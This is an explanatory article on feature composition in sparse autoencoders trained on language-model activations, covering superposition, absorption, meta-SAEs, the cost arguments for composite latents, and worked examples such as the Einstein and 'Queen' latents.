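# Feature composition in sparse autoencoders and the composition rate

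## Sparse autoencoders and the idea of an atomic feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part is a *latent*, an entry in a dictionary that the SAE learns. Researchers hope each latent stands for one simple property of the text, but some stand for several. In *feature composition*, training merges separate properties into a single latent, such as one for "red square" when the language model represents "red" and "square" separately. The *composition rate* is meant to measure how much of this merging has happened in a dictionary, and researchers compute it by training a second autoencoder on the first.

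### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. This vector has 1,280 entries in OpenAI's GPT-2 large and 3,584 in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Later layers work from these vectors, so they must contain, in some form, whatever the model has computed about the text so far.

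Single entries are mostly hard to interpret, because one entry may respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked instead with directions in the space of activation vectors. A *feature*, on this account, is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", and each feature $i$ has its own direction $w_i$. An activation vector is then roughly a weighted sum,

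$$x \approx \sum_i a_i w_i,$$

where $a_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present and is zero when the feature is absent. Older work on word vectors supplies the best-known illustration. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", which suggests that royalty and gender have separate directions.

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other. If the angles can be slightly off 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $n$, so a network can store more features than it has dimensions. This is called *superposition*, and Elhage and colleagues produced it in small networks trained on synthetic data. Superposition causes interference, which means that a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active.

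*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength $t$, measuring along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the features exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, their vectors cancel, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at the same time.

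Researchers use sparse autoencoders to guess the features of a trained language model from its activation vectors alone. Nobody knows what these features are or how many there are, unlike in a toy network, where the experimenter chooses them.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they are

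$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries into a longer vector $f(x)$ with $m$ entries, one for each latent, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these entries to zero. The decoder then computes $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Each latent has one column of $W^{\text{dec}}$, called its *decoder direction*. When the latent is active, it adds this direction, scaled by its activation, to $\hat{x}$. The *dictionary size* is $m$. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents.

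Training minimises a loss with up to three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that use many latents, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The third, used only in some designs, revives latents that have stopped firing. The usual measure of sparsity is *L0*, the number of nonzero entries in $f(x)$, averaged over many inputs. One of the GPT-2 dictionaries has 49,152 latents and an L0 of 42.4, so on average fewer than one latent in a thousand is active on each token.

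Designs differ mainly in $\sigma$ and in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the activations (the L1 norm) as a substitute for L0, which provides no gradient for training. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps only the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs. L0 therefore averages $k$, but a single input may use more or fewer latents. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.

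This loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents. It does not refer to the language model's features, so researchers can only hope that training finds latents that match them. For this reason, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" for a concept that the model operates on and "latent" for a learned SAE direction that may or may not encode one. Other papers use the terms more loosely. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), for instance, defines L0 as the average number of active "features", meaning latents. The looser usage can also lead readers to mistake the number of latents for the number of features. Google's Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, came with a warning, repeated by Shi and colleagues, that a dictionary of 30 million latents would not show that a model has 30 million features.

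### Monosemantic and atomic

A latent is *monosemantic* if it responds to a single coherent concept. It is *atomic* if what it stands for cannot be broken down into simpler features that the model also represents. The two properties are easy to confuse, and much of the difficulty with feature composition comes from latents that are monosemantic but not atomic. Suppose that a latent fires only on red triangles. A person could easily describe it from its examples and predict when it fires on new text, so it is monosemantic. But if the model has one direction for "red" and another for "triangle", the latent is not atomic, because it combines two features that the model represents separately.

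Colour and shape look like separate things to us, but a network might represent some combination of them as a unit. When Elhage and colleagues tried to define a feature, "cat" and "car" seemed to them to be features and "cat + car" a mixture, but they found no definition they were confident in. If any function of the input can be a feature, "cat + car" is one too. If a feature must be a property that humans understand, the definition excludes properties that a model may have learned and we have not discovered. They provisionally defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. Shi and colleagues argue that because the model may itself merge features that tend to occur together, anyone who calls a merged latent an error must first say what it should have recovered.

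Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it includes every feature) and atomic (none of its units can be divided further). If SAEs found canonical units, a researcher could train one large dictionary and treat its entries as the complete list of the model's basic features.

Leask and colleagues found evidence that a smaller SAE's dictionary can be incomplete. They compared latents by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no counterpart with a similarity of 0.7 or more in a dictionary half the size. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest matches in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended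 to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had been missing information and not just describing it more coarsely. A limited check gave more support for uniqueness. When they trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different random starting points, 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other at the same threshold. To test atomicity, they trained a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of the first, and concluded that many latents in large dictionaries are not atomic.

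### Splitting, absorption, composition and sense blending

The ways in which latents fall short of features have acquired separate names, though the phenomena shade into one another.

*Feature splitting* happens when a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. In an example from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), a latent for punctuation marks splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, each of them interpretable. The dictionary no longer has a latent for punctuation in general, but the "punctuation" direction remains a component of each narrower latent's decoder direction, because commas, periods and question marks are all punctuation marks. Whether splitting is a defect depends on how the SAE is used. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues,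 2024) reports an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". The paper sees no great harm in this split, since both latents are easy to find and the pair is more useful for some purposes.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. The general latent still appears to detect its concept, but it doesn't fire in certain cases where a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin and colleagues documented an instance in Gemma 2 2B. One latent tracks words that start with "S" quite well but does not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The second latent's decoder direction has a small component along the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as the general latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Switching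 it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but no longer had a significant effect once the researchers had removed its "starts with S" component. This is good evidence that the specific latent had absorbed the general feature, at least for this word.

In *feature composition*, a single latent merges features that are independent of each other. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for "red square". Leask and colleagues describe the extreme case. With three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can instead hold nine latents, one for each combination, and the pressure for sparsity favours this because each coloured shape then activates only one latent. The direction of a composite latent is similar to the directions of the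 features it merges. If "red" and "square" have directions at right angles and the composite direction is an equal blend of the two, its cosine similarity to each is about 0.71.

The fourth failure has no settled name. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) treats it as part of a wider "subspace blending", and a narrower label is *sense blending*. For example, a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B fires on "cookies" both in recipes and in discussions of web browsers and tracking. An SAE that Levinson trained with an added penalty against such blends had one latent for the food and two for the browser sense. Sense blending differs from composition in that it joins features that occur on different occasions rather than together. A "red square" latent fires when the input is both red and square, while the "cookies" latent fires when the text is about baking or browsers, and rarely both. Since a latent has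 only one decoder direction, it adds the same vector to the reconstruction for either sense, and other latents have to supply the difference.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) makes a similar distinction in its formal definition of reducible features. A feature is reducible if it separates into two statistically independent features, such as latitude and longitude for a place's position, or if it is a mixture of features that never occur together, such as dog breeds. The definition covers multidimensional features, so it applies to single latents only by analogy.

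The "cookies" latent can also be read more charitably as a feature for the word itself. The word is a property of the input, and a latent for it should fire in both contexts. Levinson's examples show that the two senses can be separated, but not that the model lacks a feature for the word. Levinson also describes the Gemma SAEs as not fully converged.

Some latents don't fit neatly into one of these classes, and the most important are those that combine a general concept with a particular token. Korznikov and colleagues found a latent in a BatchTopK SAE that fires only on the token "Queen". Its decoder direction is very nearly a weighted sum of two latents from another SAE, one for the token "Queen" and one for titles and royalty. The direction has two parts, as in composition, but they are not independent in the way that colour and shape are. "Queen" usually implies royalty (the rock band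 is an exception), just as "short" always implies "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues trace absorption to this kind of hierarchy, in which the specific feature never occurs without the general one. Korznikov and colleagues also describe the royalty concept as "absorbed" by the "Queen" latent.

Such a *concept-plus-token latent* therefore lies on the border between composition and absorption. Classifying it more exactly requires looking at the rest of the dictionary. If a general royalty latent exists but fails to fire on "Queen", this is absorption. If the dictionary has only a separate latent for each royal title, it is closer to splitting. The "Queen" latent could have the same decoder direction in both cases, and the composition rate is computed from decoder directions alone.

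## Why sparse training produces composite latents

Levinson notes that neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term in an SAE's loss directly penalises a latent for blending features. A composite latent can therefore lower the loss, and in small cases the reduction is easy to calculate.

### Colours and shapes

The example of coloured shapes comes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on neural coding. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, points out that a linear detector for "red" would work on a network with one neuron for each coloured shape, even though none of its neurons stands for red.

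To turn the example into an SAE problem, suppose a language model represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, $c_1, c_2, c_3$ and $s_1, s_2, s_3$, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Every input has one colour and one shape, so its activation vector is $x = c_i + s_j$.

An atomic dictionary has six latents, one for each direction. It reconstructs every input exactly with two active latents, each with an activation of 1, so L0 and the L1 penalty (the sum of the activations) are both 2. A composite dictionary has nine latents, with decoder directions $(c_i + s_j)/\sqrt{2}$. (Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives each direction length 1. Without a fixed length, an SAE could avoid the L1 penalty by pairing tiny activations with long decoder directions.) A single latent with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs each input exactly, so L0 is 1 and the L1 penalty is about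 1.41.

Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the composite one has the lower loss at any penalty weight above zero. Its encoder is also simple, since the latent for colour $i$ and shape $j$ computes $\sqrt{2}\,(c_i + s_j)\cdot x - \sqrt{2}$, which equals $\sqrt{2}$ for its own pair and is zero or negative for every other pair.

For $K$ attributes with $v$ values each, an atomic dictionary needs $Kv$ latents and a fully composite one needs $v^K$. Moving from the atomic to the composite dictionary reduces L0 from $K$ to 1 and the L1 penalty from $K$ to $\sqrt{K}$.

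| Attributes | Values of each | Atomic latents | Composite latents | L1 cost, atomic | L1 cost, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 100,000 | 5 | 2.24 |

Composition requires a larger dictionary, but the loss doesn't penalize dictionary size. Dictionary size still limits how many attributes an SAE can merge. Merging five attributes with ten values each would take 100,000 latents, more than the 98,304 in the largest GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained. An SAE can also merge only some of the attributes. Merging two of them takes 100 latents instead of 20 and lowers L0 by one.

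The calculation assumes that colour and shape always have the same strength. If the colour has strength $a$ and the shape has strength $b$, one composite latent leaves a squared error of $(a-b)^2/2$, while two atomic latents leave none. The composite latent then gives a lower total loss only if the two strengths roughly match or the sparsity penalty is large enough to outweigh the error.

### Features that sometimes occur together

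Every input in this example has a colour and a shape, but most features of text are absent most of the time. Take two independent features, A and B, each present with probability $p$. Two atomic latents have an expected L0 of $2p$. Now add a third latent that replaces both of them when A and B occur together. One latent is active whenever at least one feature is present, so the expected L0 is

$$2p - p^2.$$

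At $p = 0.1$ this lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19. At $p = 0.01$ it lowers L0 from 0.02 to 0.0199, a reduction of half a percent. If the features are not independent and occur together with probability $q$, L0 falls by $q$ and the L1 penalty falls by $(2-\sqrt{2})\,q$, or about $0.59q$. The incentive therefore exists even for independent features, as Leask and colleagues say, but it is tiny unless the features are common or tend to occur together.

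A composite latent for A and B makes the code sparser only if the separate latents for A and B switch off when both features are present. An encoder can do this by subtracting B's strength from the input to A's latent, and A's strength from the input to B's latent. A's latent then detects "A without B", which looks like absorption to anyone who expected it to detect A.

The third latent also takes up a place in the dictionary that could have gone to another feature. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, imagines a dictionary with three latents and a model with three features: A, B and a rare third one. The SAE may learn latents for A, for B and for their combination, and miss the rare feature. Suppose all features have strength 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$. If we ignore the slight shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes in activations, a latent for the rare feature lowers the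 loss by about 0.9 each time that feature occurs. A latent for the combination lowers it by about 0.06 each time A and B occur together. Training therefore favors the combination only if it is more than about fifteen times as common as the rare feature.

Combinations that common probably exist, since feature frequencies in text differ enormously. But the calculation also suggests that a small dictionary should use most of its latents for features it doesn't yet represent. A large dictionary that already covers the features worth representing has no better use for its remaining latents than combinations, even if each one reduces the loss only slightly. Composition should therefore increase with spare capacity and with how often features co-occur.

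Till doubts that lowering the sparsity penalty would prevent composite latents, because a weak penalty also lets the SAE represent features as arbitrary mixtures of latents. A commenter on the post noted that with unlimited latents and data, an SAE could have one latent for every possible input. It would then reconstruct each input perfectly with a single active latent but reveal nothing about the structure of the data. Till replied that a one-layer encoder probably couldn't stop latents for similar inputs from firing as well.

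### Concepts and tokens

The "Queen" latent, which joins a token to the concept of royalty, is an especially efficient composite because it lowers L0 without requiring an additional latent. Suppose royalty is present with probability $r$ and the token "Queen" with probability $t$. Two atomic latents have an expected L0 of $r + t$. Because "Queen" almost always implies royalty, both are present with probability close to $t$, so merging them lowers expected L0 to about $r$. The "Queen" latent's decoder direction gains a royalty component, and the general royalty latent stops firing on that token. This introduces an error only when "Queen" means the rock band.

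If the token occurs once in 10,000 tokens, the merger saves 0.0001 active latents per token, while merging two independent features of that frequency would save 0.00000001 and take up a place in the dictionary. This is a good reason to expect many composite latents in language models to combine a concept with a token.

Other latents combine a token with a context, even though the token also appears in other contexts. Till discusses an earlier study by Anthropic, in which a dictionary of 512 latents had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. The study suggested that the model's true features might be finer still, and that a single latent in a small dictionary covers several of them. Till thinks the model more likely has separate features for "the", for mathematics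 and for topology, and that a larger dictionary has room for rarer combinations.

Both accounts predict that latents become more specific as the dictionary grows. Till proposed distinguishing them by checking whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is roughly the sum of a "the" direction and a mathematics direction. The "Queen" latent's direction fits this pattern.

### Composition in toy models

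In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) looked for composition in the smallest possible case, two attributes with two values each. Each input had four entries, $x_1, x_2, y_1, y_2$, with one $x$ and one $y$ nonzero. A small network learned to compress these inputs into two dimensions and reconstruct them. It placed $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite directions along one axis, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ likewise along the other. The researchers then trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the two-dimensional activations, using five learning rates and five penalty weights.

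When the two nonzero entries always had equal strength, the SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions, which combine an $x$ with a $y$. Only one of the five SAEs that the post shows in detail had a latent for any true feature. When the strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. In a last test, 75% of the inputs had only one nonzero entry, so the SAEs were often trained on features in isolation. More of them learned true features, but many still did not.

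In the comments, a reader named Lawrence objected that these diagonals are the natural directions of the data. When the strengths are equal, every activation vector lies on a diagonal. A vector with two entries of size $A$ requires a total latent activation of $2A$ if the latents follow the axes and $\sqrt{2}A$ if they follow the diagonals. Anders agreed that in this case the SAE wasn't really learning composed features, because the true features of the data were not the intended ones. Another reader added that nobody could tell from the activations which directions the experimenters had started from.

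When strengths vary independently, points spread evenly over a square vary equally in every direction, so Lawrence was not strictly correct to also call the diagonals the principal directions. The diagonals, which the SAEs learned, still have a slightly lower average L1 penalty. A point with strengths $a$ and $b$ has a penalty of $a + b$ along the axes, which averages 1, and $\sqrt{2}\max(a,b)$ along the diagonals, which averages about 0.94.

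By the same calculation, the true features have the lower penalty in the last test. If the network arranges the features as before and the SAE has four latents, the average penalty is about 0.63 along the axes and 0.77 along the diagonals. The sparsity penalty therefore doesn't explain the combinations that remained in that test, and poor optimisation is a likelier cause. Till had noticed signs of poor optimisation in the experiment with equal strengths, where most settings did not produce the perfectly diagonal directions that would have minimised the loss. Anders replied that larger dictionaries seemed to get stuck less often. The experiments show that SAEs can learn combinations, but they are weak evidence about how often the sparsity penalty causes combinations to replace features that could have been recovered from the data.

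### Composition inside the language model

The argument so far assumes that the language model keeps features separate and the SAE merges them. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) consider how the model itself might combine features. Leask and colleagues cite this paper for the prediction that sparsity penalties cause composition, but Wattenberg and Viégas make a different argument. They expect a capable SAE to recover sparse, independent features, and they attribute the problem to how models represent relations.

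A plain sum of features cannot distinguish a duck on top of a capybara from a capybara on top of a duck. A model might therefore bind each feature to a role. One way is to transform one of the two representations with a matrix before adding them, $z = x + Ay$. Each feature $v_i$ then has a second direction, $Av_i$, and an SAE would find $2m$ directions for $m$ features. Another way is to multiply the representations and project the result, with a linear map $\pi$, back to the original number of dimensions:

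$$r = \pi(xy^{\mathsf T}) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, \pi(v_i v_j^{\mathsf T}).$$

This produces up to $m^2$ directions, one for each ordered pair of features. If a model worked this way, a latent for a pair would correspond to something the model represents, not to an error in which the SAE merged the parts.

The two explanations imply different angles between related latents. When an SAE merges features by adding their directions in equal parts, two composite latents that share a feature, such as "red square" and "red circle", have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Under multiplicative binding, the similarity between the pairs $(i,j)$ and $(i,k)$ depends on $(v_i \cdot v_i)(v_j \cdot v_k)$, which is close to zero if $v_j$ and $v_k$ are nearly orthogonal. If $\pi$ also roughly preserves angles, the directions for the two pairs would be nearly orthogonal too. In Anthropic's dictionaries, latents with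 related meanings had similar directions, which fits addition better. Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural and leave open whether real networks use either kind of binding.

### When the best SAE is a mixed one

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, give the cost argument a more general form. They describe an SAE by its rate (the expected L0), its distortion (the expected squared error) and its polysemanticity. For $m$ latents with decoder directions $d_i$ and true feature directions $v_\ell$, polysemanticity is

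$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\right).$$

A latent that lines up with one feature contributes 0 to the sum, and an equal mixture of two features at right angles contributes 0.5. By this measure a "red square" latent is polysemantic, although it responds to one coherent concept.

Their most general theorem is that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never improve the best rate available at a given distortion, or the best distortion at a given rate. This follows from the definitions, because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. It doesn't follow that a stricter limit ever makes either one worse. To show that it can, they assume that feature directions are at right angles, that each feature is either absent or present with strength 1, and that each latent adds one or more whole features. The rate and distortion of any atomic dictionary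 then add up to the expected number of active features.

For coloured shapes that number is 2. An atomic dictionary limited to one active latent must therefore have a distortion of 1, while a dictionary of nine composite latents has a distortion of 0 at the same rate. Dictionary size doesn't matter here, because the rate counts only active latents.

The paper's own worked example has too few latents instead of too many. Three features, $i$, $j$ and $k$, compete for two latents, and both latents may be active at once. An atomic dictionary can represent $j$ and $k$ and leave out $i$. A mixed one has a latent for $i$ and $j$ together and another for $k$. The mixed dictionary has the lower error exactly when

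$$P(i \text{ and } j) > P(j \text{ without } i),$$

that is, when $i$ accompanies $j$ more than half the time. If only one latent may be active, the condition becomes easier to meet, so a tighter sparsity limit favours mixing.

Mencattini and colleagues stress that this condition depends on how often features occur together, not on how correlated they are. Independent features that are each present 60% of the time satisfy it. Two rare features that accompany each other 40% of the time do not, although they are strongly correlated. The condition is hard for sparse features to meet, and a larger dictionary removes the shortage of latents that causes this kind of mixing. But a larger dictionary also makes room for latents that represent combinations of features, which strengthens the other cause of mixed latents.

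The researchers also trained SAEs on synthetic data with 20 features in six dimensions, varying the number of active latents and the weight of a penalty on mixing. SAEs with less mixing had a worse combination of rate and distortion, as the theory predicts. They conclude that reducing polysemanticity without worsening rate or distortion requires different training data. This conclusion applies to the best possible SAE, which training may not find.

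### What training reaches

A research agenda by Lionel Levine on the geometry of superposition includes a proof that, for a parent feature and a child feature that never occurs without it, the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the parent and child together. This matches the royalty calculation. The agenda also specifies an experiment to find out when trained SAEs recover features and when they merge them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, carried out part of it and found neither recovery nor merging.

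The synthetic data had 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. Each feature was present with probability 1/32, except that the child in a nested pair appeared only with its parent and had a probability of 1/1,024. The plan had 165 settings, which varied the fraction of nested pairs, the L1 penalty and the dictionary size. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs in ten of these settings, using 20 random starting points per setting. Full recovery meant that every feature had its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A merge meant that a latent was very close to a combination of two features and clearly distinct from both.

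None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the features, and none contained a merge, even where every pair was nested. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but for a typical feature the closest latent had a similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained on small random batches, as is more usual, covered all 165 settings and also produced no merges or full recoveries.

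Plascencia does not conclude that training missed the minimum of its loss. The proof concerns two features and assumes the best sparse code for each input is available, while the experiment had 256 features and an encoder that had to compute the code in one step. Either difference could explain the result. The incentive to merge was also small, since a nested pair occurred together only once in 1,024 inputs.

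The diffuse SAEs were also far from sparse, with 75 to 123 latents active on an average input, counting even tiny activations, although only four to eight features were present. The GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents activates about 42. The argument for composition is based on comparing codes that use as few latents as possible, and these SAEs did not come close to such a code. Their latents were not atomic either, even when they did not count as merges, because a merge is defined as a clean combination of two features, which excludes directions that mix many. The experiment therefore shows that we cannot infer what a trained dictionary contains from a proof about the best one. In GPT-2, however, Leask and colleagues found latents in larger dictionaries that each closely resembled several latents in a smaller one, as merging would predict.

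## Finding the parts of a single latent

A latent that resembles several latents in a smaller dictionary may be a combination of them, but the resemblance does not show which parts it has or how much each contributes. To find out, researchers take the latent's decoder direction $d$ and look for a short sum of simpler directions,

$$d \approx \sum_j b_j m_j, \qquad b_j \ge 0,$$

in which only a few of the coefficients $b_j$ are above zero. They then work out what each $m_j$ stands for and check whether the result makes sense. An SAE solves the same problem for activation vectors. The main choice is where the simpler directions come from. A researcher can learn them from the decoder directions themselves, which is what a meta-SAE does, or borrow them from another SAE.

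### The first meta-SAE

Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) built the first meta-SAE in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, and Leask and colleagues, largely the same team, developed the work into a paper. They trained the meta-SAE on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 Small SAE with 49,152 latents, one vector per latent, rather than on text. The meta-SAE is a BatchTopK SAE with 2,304 latents, called *meta-latents*, and it uses four on average to reconstruct each decoder direction. BatchTopK limits only the average, so one latent can have six parts and another just one. The data set is very small for an SAE, so they passed over it many times during training, about 670 in the first version and 2,000 in the paper's.

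The method depends on the meta-SAE having a small dictionary. A meta-SAE with 49,152 meta-latents could copy every decoder direction without decomposing any of them. With 2,304, it has to find directions that many latents share, and each meta-latent contributes to about 85 latents on average. The small dictionary also makes the reconstruction less accurate, and the paper's meta-SAE captures only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions.

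A meta-latent responds to latents rather than text, so researchers have to infer its meaning from the latents that use it. Leask and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to do this. The model first described each SAE latent from passages on which the latent fires. For each meta-latent, it then read the descriptions and top passages of all the latents that share it, and described what they had in common. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues could not interpret the most widely used meta-latent, which is active on 2% of the latents, or nearly a thousand of them. They suggest it may be an average direction for whatever the other meta-latents leave unexplained.

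### Einstein, rugby and "parted"

One latent in the GPT-2 dictionary fires on references to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE gives it six parts:

| Meta-latent | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

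The description is recognisable but imprecise. For example, Einstein's physics appears as electricity and energy rather than relativity or quantum mechanics, which are rarer topics.

The six parts also leave out much of the Einstein direction. If a direction of length 1 were an equal blend of six perpendicular directions of length 1, each coefficient would be about 0.41 and their squares would sum to 1. The squares of Einstein's coefficients sum to 0.37. If the meta-latents' directions have length 1 and are roughly perpendicular, nearly two thirds of the Einstein direction, measured by squared length, lies outside them. Overlap between the parts would change that figure, but Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues agree that the meta-latents don't fully account for the Einstein latent. The remainder may be unique to Einstein, or it may have parts of its own. Levinson, who retells the example, thinks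 the Einstein latent may still be a good use of a dictionary entry.

Five of the parts concern who Einstein was, and the sixth concerns how his name is spelled. Other latents also combine meaning with the form of a word. A latent for rugby has parts for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, activities in general, and words starting with "R". One for Paris has parts for French city names, capital cities, Romance languages, and words with an "-us" sound. These latents therefore closely resemble concept-plus-token latents such as "Queen". They also resemble the absorbing latent for "short", but a decomposition alone cannot show whether the dictionary has a general capital-E latent that fails to fire on "Einstein".

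Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues say the rugby example and two others shown with it are slightly cherry-picked. Even in these examples, some parts are vague or only loosely related to the latent. A latent for the Android operating system has parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, the last perhaps because of Silicon Valley. A latent for democratic principles and social equality has parts such as "themes of personal development".

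They also show two latents that they picked at random. One fires on "parted", as in "parted ways" or "parted company", and has five parts:

- ending or stopping (0.35)
- phrases such as "iron out" and "ramp down" (0.27)
- words for a part, portion or piece (0.27)
- crossings and boundaries (0.23)
- collaborations (0.18)

The third of these probably reflects the form of the word, since people who part ways are not dividing anything into portions. The crossings part may help the model predict the next word, "ways", since it seems to be linked to words like "path" and "road". A decoder direction can carry information about what the model will predict as well as what it has read, and a label based only on where latents fire may miss this. The other random latent is for phrases like "sheet of" and "wall of". It has several sensible parts for kinds of "of" phrase, and one part, for user prompts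 with "to", that has no obvious connection. If these two latents are representative, typical decompositions are reasonable but less neat than Einstein's.

Meta-latents can also show what happens when a latent splits. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues trained another meta-SAE on the combined decoder directions of eight GPT-2 dictionaries, which range in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. In the dictionary with 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" has a single part, for speaking. In the next larger dictionary it splits into seven latents, which keep the speaking part and mostly add others. "Talk" as a noun gains a part for verbs used as nouns, and "talk" at the start of a sentence gains one for imperatives. The researchers point out that broad latents recur in several of the eight dictionaries, so the meta-SAE is trained on near-copies of them, which favors giving each broad latent its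 own meta-latent. The single part for "talk" may result from this repetition and not show that the latent is simple.

### Borrowing the parts from another SAE

Korznikov and colleagues (2025) took the other route and tried to write decoder directions from a BatchTopK SAE as sparse sums of decoder directions from OrtSAE, a design that penalises latents for pointing in similar directions. Both SAEs had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70, and came from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. They kept a decomposition only if the sum had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the original direction and every coefficient was at least 0.1. A similarity of 0.95 leaves less than a tenth of the squared length unexplained, which is a far closer fit than the meta-SAE's typical one.

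The "Queen" latent, with its token part and its royalty part, met both conditions. A latent for the token "jaw" has three parts:

- the token "jaw"
- the mouth and oral concepts
- the token "aw"

Here too, a latent's parts include both spelling and concepts. A "module" latent combines its own token with the concepts of parts and segments and of complex systems. A latent for climate terms combines those terms with weather and the broader environment.

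In all four examples, one of the parts fires on much the same text as the original latent. The BatchTopK and OrtSAE "Queen" latents both fire only on that token, so a reader could not tell them apart from the passages on which they fire. They differ only in their decoder directions, and one of them also adds royalty to the reconstruction. Having a part so close to the original also explains why the fit is so much better than Einstein's. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has room for one for the token "Queen", whereas a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents has to leave most word-specific information in its error.

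Korznikov and colleagues describe the "Queen" example in terms of absorption, although they define absorption and composition as separate failures. Their thresholds also select for successful cases, and they give four examples without reporting the share of latents that passed.

The parts may also depend on which SAE they come from. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When SAEs with 131,000 latents were trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across different starting weights, much lower than the 94% that Leask and colleagues found for GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size. If a large dictionary can change this much by chance, a second OrtSAE might divide "jaw" differently, which would be worth checking.

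Levinson matched latents across SAEs by when they fire instead of by their directions. This suits sense blends, whose parts occur on different occasions. One latent in an ordinary SAE for GPT-2 large fires on "too" both in "too hot" and in "me too". Another SAE, which Levinson trained to resist decomposition, has a latent for each sense. The ordinary latent's firing has a correlation of 0.71 with the first and 0.80 with the second. The separation seems incomplete, because the two narrower latents must share some tokens. If they never fired together, or did so only by chance, the squared correlations could not add up to more than 1, and they add up to 1.14. A latent for "let" divides more cleanly into invitations ("let's go"), transitions ("let me now turn to") and permission, with squared correlations that add up to 0.90.

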